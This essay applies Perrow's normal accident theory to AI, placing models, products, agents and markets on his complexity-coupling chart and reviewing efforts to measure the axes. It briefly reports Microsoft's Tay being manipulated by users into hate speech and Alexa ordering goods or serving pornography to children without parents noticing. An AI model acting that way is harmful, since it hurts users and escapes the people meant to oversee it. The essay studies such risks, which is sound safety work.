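# Where frontier AI sits on Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling

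## Perrow's theory of normal accidents and his chart

Normal accident theory is a sociological account of why some technologies have serious accidents however carefully organisations run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in full in *Normal Accidents: Living with High-Risk Technologies* (1984). The theory uses two properties of a system to explain these accidents. Interactive complexity is the degree to which the system's parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, hidden or hard to understand at the time. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly and unavoidably affects others, because there is little slack, delay or room for substitution. Perrow argued that a system with a lot of both will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have designed out.

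Perrow drew a chart with complexity and coupling as its axes and placed about two dozen technologies and organisations on it, from nuclear plants to the post office. The chart long predates large AI models, so placing AI on it requires knowing what the axes measure and how he judged his own cases.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor in Pennsylvania. The reactor had two water loops. The primary loop carried heat out of the core under high pressure, and water in the secondary loop absorbed that heat, turned to steam and drove the turbine. With its pumps stopped, the secondary loop could no longer carry the heat away. According to *Book Review Normal Accidents*, an Ohio University course summary of Perrow's book, the trigger was probably a false control signal caused by perhaps a cup of water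 leaking from some seals.

Emergency pumps then started as designed, but valves left closed after maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have warned the operators. Pressure in the primary loop rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed once the pressure had fallen far enough, but it stuck open while a light on the control panel indicated that it had shut.

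Perrow's 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* explains that the valve had already failed once at this reactor, and that the cheap remedy had been to add the indicator light. The light was wired to the command instead of the valve, so it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *three mile island incident summary 28 mar 79* lists this design among the root causes. All four failures (pumps, closed valves, stuck valve, misleading light) occurred within the first thirteen seconds.

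About a third of the coolant drained through the open valve over 140 minutes. The operators had no instrument that measured the water level in the core. They could see only the level in the pressurizer, a surge tank that normally holds half water and half steam and cushions the pipes against shocks. That level was high and rising, so they assumed the core was well covered. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency water that was cooling the core. More than half the core melted, but very little radiation got out. *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports no detectable health effects and an average extra dose of about 1 millirem for the two million people nearby, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

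The presidential commission that investigated put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow disputes that verdict, largely because the experts had also been unsure of the right response. In September 1977 operators at a similar plant near Toledo, Ohio, had cut back the emergency water in the same way. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactors, wrote a memo asking the company to warn its customers. The memo circulated within the company until after the Three Mile Island accident nineteen months later, partly because other experts there feared that leaving the water on would overfill the tank. The company then rushed out new instructions, which proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the final version was close to the old one. The night shift had minutes to find a response that specialists had failed to settle in a year and a half. Perrow calls such mistakes "retrospective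 errors" because they become errors only once somebody knows the outcome.

Perrow mentions the view that the closed valves were not an important cause, and he gives little weight to the trigger. Each of the four failures would have been easy to handle by itself, and three of them had happened before.

### Incidents, accidents and the word "normal"

Perrow divides a system into four levels. A part is a single item, such as a valve or a meter. A unit is a collection of parts that does one job, such as a steam generator. Several units make up a subsystem, such as the secondary cooling loop with its pumps and piping. One or two dozen subsystems make up the whole system, which in these examples is a nuclear plant.

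An incident damages only parts or a unit, while an accident damages a subsystem or the whole system. An incident is still an incident even if it stops the system's output, according to *Complexity, Coupling, and Catastrophe* (2010), an engineer's digest of the definitions. For example, a plant that loses a day's production to a jammed valve has had an incident. Designers often put backup devices at the boundary between units and subsystems, and whether the backup works can decide whether an event becomes an incident or an accident.

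Perrow distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in an expected order. In a system accident, his technical term for a normal accident, several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. A long chain of failures is still a component failure accident if the people who designed and ran the system could have anticipated how each failure would lead to the next. The classification does not depend on the amount of damage.

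As a result, the most famous disasters mostly fall outside the theory. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow denies that the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, the Exxon Valdez oil spill or the gas leak at Bhopal, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, were truly system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them. Even a complex and tightly coupled system can have a plain component failure. Perrow classifies the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor near Detroit this way. A piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety device came loose inside the reactor and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

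System accidents are a small minority of accidents. When Perrow was writing, American nuclear operators filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, and he guessed that 90% described incidents rather than accidents. He estimated that perhaps 5% or 10% of the remaining 300 or so were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. None of these was known to have hurt anyone outside the plants.

Perrow therefore calls accidents "normal" because their possibility is built into the system, not because they are frequent. He makes a comparison with death, quoted in the page-by-page extracts in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022): "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short note on aviation safety, objects that properties like complexity are standing conditions and cannot produce an event by themselves; something has to fail first. That is correct,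 but it does little to weaken Perrow's theory. He assumes that something will always fail, whether the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment, and his theory is about what happens next.

Perrow's definition of a normal accident changed over the years. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he reserved the term for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and failures still interact and cascade, and he therefore excluded both Fukushima and Chernobyl. This stricter definition fits his founding case, Three Mile Island, poorly, since his encyclopedia article concedes that the people running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard. The original test, whether anyone anticipated the interaction, is easier to apply because it doesn't require judging how hard people tried.

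### What makes interactions complex

*Accidents, Normal* reduces the first axis to eight contrasts. The last column here puts the complex side of each into everyday words.

| Complex | Linear | What the complex side means |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Spatial segregation | Unrelated things sit side by side, so a leak in one gets into the other |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections | One part serves several others, and its failure strikes them all at once |
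| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | Trouble in one section can travel into the next |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | Few people or materials can stand in for missing ones |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | An output comes back round as an input, so a fault can feed itself |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls | Turning one knob changes what another knob does |
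| Indirect information | Direct information | Operators infer the state of things from a stand-in, such as the valve light |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | People know that the process works, and are less sure why |

Perrow illustrates proximity with the Dauntless Colocotronis, a tanker that grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked along a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Drawings of the ship would not have shown a link between the cargo and the engine. Later, a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions, and shut it again. They believed the oil was giving off explosive gas, but the explosions came from three small, nearly empty gas cylinders that somebody had reasonably stored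 behind the door.

There is usually a good reason for a common-mode connection. Chemical plants save fuel by using a heat exchanger to take heat from one process and warm another with it. When the exchanger fails, both processes go wrong at once, and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together.

Staff at NORAD, the North American air defence command, also had to rely on indirect information, like the operators who watched the valve light. A faulty 46-cent chip changed a routine test message so that it reported incoming missiles. Staff knew what they had told the equipment to send, but they had no monitor that showed what it was sending.

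Perrow uses "complex" to describe how the parts of a system interact, not how sophisticated it is. Building fighter aircraft is very intricate but still linear, because the steps affect one another in an expected and visible order, while a university is complex despite having hardly any machinery. Every system consists mostly of linear interactions. The Ohio summary gives rough figures of perhaps 90% for the systems most prone to system accidents and 99% for safer ones. A small share of hidden connections is therefore enough to make a system prone to these accidents, and an observer will see almost none of those connections on an ordinary day.

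### What makes coupling tight

The second axis has six contrasts.

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling | What the tight side means |
|---|---|---|
| No delays in processing | Delays possible | The process will not wait while people think |
| Fixed sequences | Order can change | Step three cannot come before step two |
| One method only | Alternative methods | There is no other road to the same result |
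| Little slack | Slack available | No spare time, people, supplies or capacity |
| Buffers and backups designed in | Buffers and backups also turn up by luck | The only safety net is the one somebody planned |
| Substitutes few and designed in | Substitutes also turn up by luck | Nothing lying around will do as a replacement |

The time available to respond matters most in practice, and Three Mile Island shows how much it depends on design choices. The steam generators in its Babcock & Wilcox reactor could boil dry within two or three minutes, while rival designs allowed 15 or 30. The Babcock & Wilcox design was commercially attractive because the reactor could keep running when the turbine shut down.

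The lower rows of the table concern improvisation. In a loosely coupled system, people can usually borrow a part, call in a colleague or do tomorrow's job today. In a tightly coupled one, they recover mostly with aids that designers thought of in advance, though after the accident at Three Mile Island engineers cooled the core with two pumps that nobody had designed for the purpose. One soon failed and the other ran for days. Perrow also saw a danger in loosely coupled systems, where designers count on this kind of luck and leave out quite obvious safety devices.

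Complex organisations can differ in how tightly coupled they are. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that many health care organisations would meet Perrow's definition of complexity, but only hospitals would count as tightly coupled, because they must often complete a treatment within a set time once they begin it.

Substitution appears in both tables, so the axes overlap slightly. This is one of several reasons to doubt that anyone can measure them precisely.

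### The four cells

On the chart, interactions run from linear on the left to complex on the right, and coupling from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. These are some of Perrow's placements:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport, some continuous processing (drugs, bread) | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
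| **Loose coupling** | Post office, assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research and development firms, welfare agencies |

The post office is in the safest cell of the chart, where interactions are linear and coupling is loose. If a sorting machine breaks down, workers can see the sacks pile up, and the letters can wait until the next day.

Universities constantly produce surprises, because nobody can foresee how a new course, a resignation and a change in admissions will affect one another. But another teacher can take the class, students can take courses in a different order, and a dean can withdraw a bad decision before it does much harm. Unexpected interactions are unwelcome in a reactor, but Perrow adds that universities value them.

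A dam is tightly coupled but linear. When it begins to fail, the engineers understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it, because the failure of one component brings down the next. This is a component failure accident, and it can be terrible. In 1972 the failure of a small industrial dam destroyed the whole community of Buffalo Creek, West Virginia. A 1985 law-journal review of the book, headed *Normal Accidents*, gave computer programs as another example of tight coupling with linear steps, since a program runs in a predetermined order but leaves only microseconds to catch a fault. Perrow later listed software failures among the possible additions to the dangerous cell, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled.

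The nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Its complexity lets failures combine in a way that the operators cannot understand for some critical period, and its tight coupling removes the time they would need to work it out. In a tightly coupled system that isn't complex, such as the dam, operators at least know what the problem is. People in a complex but loosely coupled system, such as the university, can be baffled for a week without much harm. When a system has both properties, the damage spreads while people are still acting on a wrong picture of the problem. A response that is correct for the imagined problem can then worsen the real one, as it did when the operators cut back the emergency water. The combination also places conflicting demands on management, since tight coupling calls for central control and complexity for local judgement.

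The two axes may not be independent. In his 1981 article, Perrow used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as if they meant the same thing, and he separated them only in the book. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that tightly coupled design leads to interactive complexity because it connects everything to everything else. This is partly right, but it does not always hold, since a dam is very tightly coupled and has few hidden connections. The paper also argues that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, or backup parts, which does add complexity, while designers can also remove hazards or simplify and decouple the system.

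Systems can move on the chart, and Perrow gives examples in both directions. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once rules on separation and narrow flight lanes kept aircraft apart. The tanker Torrey Canyon moved the other way during a single voyage, with no change in its technology. Its captain had to catch high water at Milford Haven in Wales or wait five days, so he saved about six hours by steering through the Scilly Isles at full speed. He met fishing boats, turned too late and lost 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow argues that the pressure to arrive on time brought hazards closer together and used up the slack, and so moved the ship towards the complex and tightly coupled corner of the chart.

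The chart shows how prone systems are to system accidents, but not how severe those accidents would be. Perrow measured severity by catastrophic potential, the number of people an accident could kill or harm, including bystanders and future generations. This measure, with a second chart, led him to advise abandoning some technologies.

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains for general use and that many different products are built on. The provider is the company that runs such a model and sells access to it. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions through software tools to finish a task, with little or no human direction between steps. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), minor defects in a foundation model can spread to the many settings that use it, which makes the model a common-mode connection in Perrow's terms.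 *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that such a model looks like one component but combines a vast number of components, inputs and human decisions.

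## Which AI system is being placed: a model, a product, an agent or a market

Anyone placing AI on Perrow's chart has to decide first where the system begins and ends. Perrow had to do the same for older technologies. He plotted aircraft and airways as separate points, although every airliner belongs to both. In *Accidents, Normal* he lists aircraft separately from the air transport system, which includes weather information, traffic control and airfields. Writers who have placed AI since 2018 disagree about how tightly coupled it is, largely because they drew the system's boundary in different places.

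### Four boundaries

The word "AI" covers at least four systems of increasing size.

| System | Inside the boundary | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The trained network that turns an input into an output | Whatever supplies the input or uses the output |
| Product | The model, its instructions, documents, filters and interface, and the staff who run it | Software that the product cannot operate |
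| Agent with its tools | The product and the software it can operate, such as payment or email systems | Other firms and their systems |
| Market | The providers, and all the products and firms that share their models | The rest of the economy |

Staff belong inside the product's boundary because they often decide what happens to its output. Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that every AI system is deployed by a human organisation, so in high-risk uses the people and the software have to be reliable together.

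Studying a model in isolation can reveal a good deal about its complexity but very little about its coupling. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, treat the connection between an AI's output and the things it affects as an instance of coupling. Without that connection, a wrong output harms nobody and can go uncorrected indefinitely. *Unsafe at any AUC* makes the related complaint that many approaches to AI confuse safety with better functionality. Many accidents happen while everything in the system works as intended, so a more accurate model does not guarantee a safer product.

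The system's boundary also determines whether a failure counts as an accident, because Perrow reserved that word for damage to a subsystem or the whole system. If a faulty update wrecks one shop's chatbot, that is an accident under his definitions when the system is the chatbot, but only an incident when the system is the market, because the chatbot is then one part among thousands.

Perrow admitted that people could argue endlessly over where a part ends and a subsystem begins. Williams and Yampolskiy respond by advising analysts to repeat the analysis with several boundaries. An AI controller in a chemical plant, for example, affects an electrical signal, a valve, the flow through the valve and a reaction further downstream. Each has its own consequences, and an analyst who considers only one may overlook the others.

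They try the method on a robot vacuum cleaner. For the robot's movement around a home, they rate both coupling and complexity as moderate, because the robot constantly senses its surroundings and a small change in the room can send it along a very different path. For the cleanliness of the floor, they find loose coupling and linear interactions, because if the robot breaks, the floor just slowly gets dirty. The risk of a system accident is medium in the first analysis and low in the second, although the machine and its software are the same.

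They estimated the worst damage from the robot's movement at about $200, considering furniture, the robot itself and perhaps a very small pet. A footnote adds that a similar robot had since become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. Trying several boundaries makes an analysis more thorough, but it can still miss harms like this one.

### Earlier placements of AI

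The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2018) made an early attempt to apply Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*. He argued that many AI applications might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. His argument that AI is complex mostly concerns the algorithm. Learned networks are opaque, and nobody can test one against every situation it will meet. Operators may not know what a near miss would look like, so they could get few warnings before a serious failure.

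He argues that these algorithms are tightly coupled because people connect them to networks and rivals. His examples are high-frequency trading, cyberspace and the battlefield, where machines react to one another faster than a supervisor can step in. He also raises the possibility of a "flash war", a military counterpart to sudden market crashes involving trading algorithms.

Maas exempted uses in which human organisations act slowly on the output. Software that advises on prison sentences may be badly biased, but courts move slowly enough for people to spot errors or test the results for statistical discrepancies. Similar algorithms can therefore be tightly coupled in trading and loosely coupled in court. Maas was considering the whole assembly of sensors, algorithms and human operators, which comes closest to the agent with its tools.

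The exemption holds only if somebody uses the extra time. A human approval step adds delay but little slack if operators approve requests without checking them. Maas himself cites the Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 war in Iraq. Their operators were nominally in control, but they could trust the system so completely that they approved even its mistaken requests out of habit.

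Maas makes another exception for fields such as healthcare and transport, where everyone involved wants safe operation and has a reason to share lessons. This exception is weaker because using shared lessons to run a system more carefully doesn't change its position on the chart. The position changes only if people use those lessons to redesign the system, as some of Maas's remedies would require.

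In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) added "Current AI" and "Future AI Models" to Perrow's chart. They considered current models highly complex but not tightly coupled, because few systems piped models together. They expected coupling to tighten as developers combined models with one another and with other machines, for example by letting a language model work the brakes and steering of a self-driving car.

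As evidence of complexity, they mention that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. This is weak evidence in Perrow's sense, because his axis measures unexpected interactions, not size. Their example of machine translation is better. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, such as labelling parts of speech and then replacing words, and developers could check each step and stop an error from spreading. Now a single network does the whole job without those checkpoints, so people have to infer what went wrong from the finished translation, which is what Perrow meant by indirect information.

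In the essay, Bianchi and colleagues deny that the models of the time were tightly coupled, but describe voice assistants as tightly coupled to speech recognition, credit cards and outside apps. Children had asked Amazon's Alexa for a song and received pornography, or had used it to order toys without their parents noticing. The two statements are consistent because they concern different systems. Models rarely passed their output to other models when the essay appeared, but products built on models could already spend a family's money. The chart shows the models, while the voice assistants are products and, once they can place orders, come close to being agents.

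Bianchi and colleagues add two properties to Perrow's axes. "Availability" means that almost anyone can obtain and run a model, which spreads the possible points of failure around the world, so it describes the market. "Incompleteness" means that AI works only up to a certain level of performance, which is mainly a property of the model. For incompleteness, they draw on Alan Chan's 2021 workshop paper *Loss of control*, which had also applied Perrow's framework to AI. They credit Chan with the point that a model can perform badly, with unwanted results, on real data that differs from its training data. That failure starts in the model, but its consequences depend on the product around it.

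The essay's placement of current AI soon became outdated. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, a blog post that summarises the essay, mentions that OpenAI had already begun to support plugins, which connect its models to other services.

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a 2024 textbook by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, draws a much wider boundary. It presents Perrow's theory as one account of accidents in sociotechnical systems, which combine technology with the organisations that operate it. Its account of the theory does not place AI on the chart, and the book warns against anchoring on the safety methods used for rockets or power plants. This caution avoids placing AI prematurely, but it leaves readers unable to tell a risky deployment from a harmless one.

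Hendrycks defines complexity as a large number of interactions between components, whereas Perrow defines it by whether people can foresee those interactions. The difference matters for AI because AI systems often have many interactions, which alone doesn't show that the interactions are hard to foresee.

Hendrycks contrasts Perrow's theory with research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have kept accidents rare in hazardous work. He leaves the dispute open, partly because both sides can cite these organisations' near misses as evidence, either of luck or of defences that worked. He also reports that these organisations usually know their technology almost completely and have run it in much the same way for decades. Neither condition holds for foundation models, so AI companies can take only limited reassurance from these organisations'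 safety record.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) focuses on the developers. It cites Perrow as background and argues that AI development has fallen into a habit first studied in the Challenger disaster, in which people repeatedly break a safety norm without anything bad happening, until they treat the breach as normal. This is a claim about how an organisation's conduct changes over time, and such a change could happen in any cell of the chart.

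### The year-2000 bug, the grid and the web

Statements about "AI" as a whole often start with one product and extend to the entire economy. After the year-2000 bug, Perrow came to doubt that his theory could apply to a system that large. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. People feared that failures in computers and embedded chips would trigger one another around the world.

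Perrow thought widespread repairs had apparently prevented a worldwide normal accident. Cash machines, credit card systems, traffic lights and numerous power plants still had faults, but these did not combine into anything catastrophic. He concluded from this that the world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought.

The evidence is less reassuring than it looks, because the repairs had removed many of the failures that might have interacted and, as Perrow notes, everybody was watching for trouble. The episode suggests that scattered failures need not combine when people are prepared for them. It doesn't show what would have happened if there had been many more failures and people hadn't expected them.

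Perrow therefore limited his theory to single systems that are hard-wired and so tightly coupled, such as a nuclear plant, an aeroplane or one part of the world's financial transactions. These systems may be only loosely coupled to one another. His theory is closest to what he called the "grid" view, which he associated with engineers. In a grid, designers fix the connections in advance, and a failure spreads along them.

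Perrow contrasted the grid with a "web", which he considered a sociological view. A web consists of many overlapping, parallel and duplicate relationships that people constantly form and drop. When one route fails, they can find another that nobody planned. Sociologists had used their discipline to challenge engineers who were too confident about safety. He saw that it could also challenge pessimists like himself, who might underestimate how well a large system recovers.

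Extra connections in a web can provide a way around a failure, but they can also help it spread. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* points out that when networks depend on one another, damage to a few points in one can do disproportionate harm in the others.

Perrow did not treat his limit as absolute either. He cites the sociologist Lee Clarke's study of an 18-storey government building in Binghamton, New York, that was contaminated with dioxins. The contamination was a simple component failure accident. But the many organisations involved then fought over what had caused it, how to define the risk, who was responsible and who controlled the cleanup. One failure to deal with the problem led to the next. Perrow concluded that a whole field of organisations can have a system accident. Showing that this has happened requires tracing the connections between the organisations,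 as Clarke did.

The same standard applies to AI across an economy, and showing that many firms use AI, or even the same model, is not enough to meet it. The year-2000 bug was a fault shared by a vast number of separate machines, and it mostly produced separate failures. If a defective model gives bad answers to a thousand firms, the damage may be enormous, but under Perrow's definitions this is a component failure accident unless the failures interact in a way nobody anticipated.

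AI looks worse than the year-2000 bug in two respects. The old programs ran on separate machines, whereas many firms now send their requests to a model on the provider's computers, so one faulty change can reach all of them at once. Everyone also knew the date of the year-2000 bug years in advance, but a flaw in a model can appear at any time, so firms cannot count on having alert staff and tested backups ready.

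*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) draws a similar boundary for groups of interacting agents. It associates unintended behaviour within the group with technical failures and inefficiency, and calls a risk "systemic" only when the behaviour affects the systems or environment around the group. A cascade among one company's agents may therefore be a system accident for the company without being an economic event.

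The pace of change also differs between levels. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI methods, AI applications and their adoption advance on different timescales, and that transformative economic effects will take decades. That forecast is open to dispute, but the distinction is useful. A company can connect a new model to its payment system in an afternoon and move its own agent up the chart, while the market's position hardly changes.

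### A customer-service assistant at each level

A shop might use a foundation model to answer questions about orders and refunds. The model by itself only turns a customer's message into a draft reply. Nobody can fully explain why one wording gets a correct answer and a slightly different wording gets a wrong one, so the model belongs on the complex side of the chart. Its coupling is loose, but only because nothing happens to the draft until somebody uses it. This puts the model near the university, but the shop can learn almost nothing about its own risks from that position.

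To make a product, the shop adds instructions, its help pages and a way to look up orders, and an employee reads each draft before sending it. More parts can now interact in unexpected ways. An outdated help page and an instruction to be generous might together produce a draft that promises a refund the shop no longer offers. An employee who notices the mistake can hold the reply, ask a colleague or call the customer. The product is therefore complex and loosely coupled, like the sentencing software that Maas exempted.

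If the shop lets the assistant send its own replies, the product moves up the chart even though the model is the same. It moves up further if the shop then dismisses the employees who could have taken over during a breakdown.

The assistant becomes an agent when the shop gives it tools to issue refunds, cancel orders and change delivery addresses. A mistaken cancellation can reach the warehouse and the accounts within seconds, and both may process it before anyone reads the conversation. Stock, payments and deliveries can also affect one another through the assistant in ways their designers never considered. This version of the example comes closest to the complex and tightly coupled corner of the chart. It is still well short of a nuclear plant, because the shop can cap refunds, hold them overnight or correct a mistaken payment, although a parcel that has gone to the wrong address is harder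 to recover.

In the market as a whole, thousands of shops, banks and airlines run similar assistants on a handful of models. Interactions are complex because outsiders can seldom tell which firms depend on which provider. Each firm may be tightly coupled to its provider, but the firms can remain loosely coupled to one another, since a bank can carry on when a shop's assistant fails, and the shop's customers can telephone or try again the next day. The market therefore sits lower on the chart than the agent, despite being far larger. It would move up if customers sent their own agents to deal with these assistants, because one mistaken cancellation could then set off new orders and refunds at other firms before any employee saw it.

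## How to score complexity and coupling, and how far the scores can be trusted

Perrow placed technologies on his chart by judgement, drawing on his study of accidents in many industries. He gave no unit or formula for either axis, so a shop can't calculate how far its refund agent is from a nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* he asks readers to rate systems by degree instead of sorting them into two classes, since even complex systems consist mostly of linear interactions.

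### The objection that the axes are too vague

Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that Perrow's concepts are ill-defined, which leaves serious ambiguity about which accidents the theory covers. He also objects that the theory offers no criteria for measuring complexity and coupling. His later paper, *Issues in safety science*, again treats the theory as problematic.

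If complexity and coupling are defined vaguely, an analyst can find both in any system that has just failed. Perrow describes an ordinary morning that goes wrong through unsuspected links between coffee and a loaned key, and between buses and a generator. He remarks that the system is suddenly more tightly coupled than anyone had realised, which may be true, but nobody could have scored that coupling beforehand.

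Perrow admitted that his chart might have the same fault. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) reprints a footnote in which he concedes that he may have inferred some positions from a rough idea of how often each system had system accidents. For example, if air traffic control had few, an analyst would conclude that it "must" be less complex and less tightly coupled, and then look for evidence of that. He saw no way to rule out this circularity in his own cases, and suggested testing the scheme on systems outside his book, with more rigorous concepts. Today's AI is such a system, but the test is fair only if people score deployments before they look at the accidents.

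Leveson and colleagues also argue that the chart makes wrong predictions. Commercial aircraft are in the dangerous corner but rarely crash, while mining is fairly low on the chart but has always been dangerous. However, the theory predicts system accidents, and Perrow attributes most mining accidents to component failures, which weakens this objection. The paper also counts oil refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing, which Perrow rated as safe, but his chart puts chemical plants in the dangerous corner, so their high accident rate supports him. If only system accidents count, anyone testing the theory must classify accidents as well as score systems, and both steps involve judgement.

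Leveson and colleagues' complaint that Perrow gave each industry a single position is harder to answer. He put space missions in the complex and tightly coupled corner, but they report that spacecraft designers use very conservative, loosely coupled designs. Leveson's group recommends scoring the design features of actual systems. For AI, that means scoring one deployment with its particular permissions and staff, because chatbots as a class have no single position.

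### A test in oil refineries

Few researchers have tried to measure complexity and coupling rather than judge them. Frederick Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) found very few tests of the theory since 1984. Wolf, partly in joint work with E. Berniker, chose refineries, which all do roughly the same job with similar hazards, so comparing them is fairer than comparing mines with aircraft.

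Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, summarises Wolf's method. He treated a refinery as a set of process units joined by pipes, with nodes where the pipes connect and where operators monitor or control flow, pressure and temperature. He used the number of units, pipes and nodes, along with knowledge of the refining process, to build an index of complexity that represents the maximum number of states the refinery could be in. Such numbers grow quickly. Ten valves that can each be open or shut allow 1,024 combinations, and an eleventh doubles that.

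Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions. To assess coupling, *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) examined the resources available to 70 American refineries between 1993 and 1997. Resources had a statistically significant relationship with the incidence of hazardous releases (p = 0.01). If there were no relationship, chance would produce one at least that strong about once in a hundred tries. Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budgets as well as from the manufacturing process. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow welcomed the refinery work as an effective measurement of both properties that supported and even extended his theory.

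This is the best evidence that measuring the two axes can be informative, but it has gaps. Wolf counted releases, fires and explosions whatever their cause, so the results link complexity to accidents in general rather than system accidents specifically. The index also rises with the number of units and pipes. A larger refinery has more places to leak, so size could explain part of the result unless the comparison controls for it.

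The index would be little use for AI because almost any language model has an enormous number of possible states, whether it drafts birthday cards or makes payments. The finding about resources is easier to apply, as the hypothesis that a company could tighten the coupling of its AI system just by cutting the staff who look after it.

### A test with office lights

Sammarco worked at the Pittsburgh mine-safety laboratory of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Mines were adopting computer-controlled machines, some of which had moved unpredictably and injured or killed people. Sammarco knew of only one earlier attempt to turn Perrow's theory into measurements, the refinery study. The test system was a simulated controller for the lights in one office, with sensors for motion, daylight and the door, and was much safer than a mining machine.

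The method starts with a diagram in which each variable is a point and each dependency is an arrow. Sammarco counted 13 attributes in Perrow's theory and found that such diagrams could represent three of them. The method measures interconnection by the number of independent paths through the diagram, which is one for a simple chain and five for the paper's example of a tangled system. It measures common-mode connections by the number of arrows leaving a point, and its measure of interacting controls includes the number of arrows entering a point. Variations on these counts produced 15 metrics.

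Thirty-two volunteers from the institute then used a more complex and a simpler version of the controller in three scenarios. Half of them used the versions in a different order from the rest, so that practice would not favour either. The volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how predictable, observable and usable the system was. Observers who did not know the purpose of the research took notes, which contributed 30% of each score. Sammarco discarded the answers of four volunteers who had given almost everything top marks although the observers' notes indicated much lower ratings.

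The largest difference was in predictability. Median scores ranged from 2.4 to 2.6 for the complex version and from 4.4 to 5 for the simple one. Five of the 15 metrics had a correlation above 0.25 with the volunteers' ratings, which was Sammarco's fairly low threshold. A count of independent paths had the strongest correlation, at 0.54.

So a few simple counts on a diagram partly matched people's sense that a system was confusing. But all three attributes concern complexity, and the study did not measure coupling. It recorded volunteers' opinions about office lights rather than accidents, and most of the volunteers had technical jobs. Sammarco warns that the metrics alone can't predict outcomes and may not work for other systems.

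The method also needs a complete specification of how each output depends on each input, which nobody has for a foundation model. A company could still draw the diagram for the software around the model, including the databases it reads and the tools it operates. For an agent, the diagram would show every permitted route but not which one the agent will take during a task.

### Williams and Yampolskiy's framework

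Williams and Yampolskiy designed their 2021 framework specifically for AI systems. For each thing the AI's output affects, called a target, an analyst estimates whether people could step in before an accident. The estimate depends on the delay before the output takes effect, how much of the system's state is visible, how often staff pay attention, and how easily they can correct a fault. To estimate the maximum damage, the analyst imagines that a hostile person controls the AI.

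The analyst then rates coupling and complexity and reads the risk of a system accident from a grid:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium |

A second grid combines the system's energy with the "knowledge gap", or how far people's use of a technology has outrun their understanding of it. It gives a rough estimate of the damage and of who might suffer it, from operators to future generations.

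One of Williams and Yampolskiy's examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took offline after users manipulated it into producing hate speech. Tay's messages went out within seconds, and its operators could not read them all. Williams and Yampolskiy rated both coupling and complexity as high, which makes the risk "catastrophic" in their first grid. The word seems to mean very prone to accidents there, which is confusing because Perrow measured severity separately. In the second grid the damage is low, because Tay had no physical effects and they rated the knowledge gap as only medium. However, they separately estimated the maximum damage as high, because hate speech could harm Microsoft's reputation. Their main remedy, having a person check each message before it goes out, was sensible.

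Some of Tay's ratings depend on hindsight. The raters put its observability at 0 or 1 out of 5 partly because Microsoft's engineers had failed to notice the accident, which is the circularity that Perrow worried about. They also gave Tay only 2 out of 5 for correctability, even though they note that switching it off had no practical downside. Their definition gives a high score when people can switch an AI off without disruption, so another analyst could follow the same instructions and reach 5.

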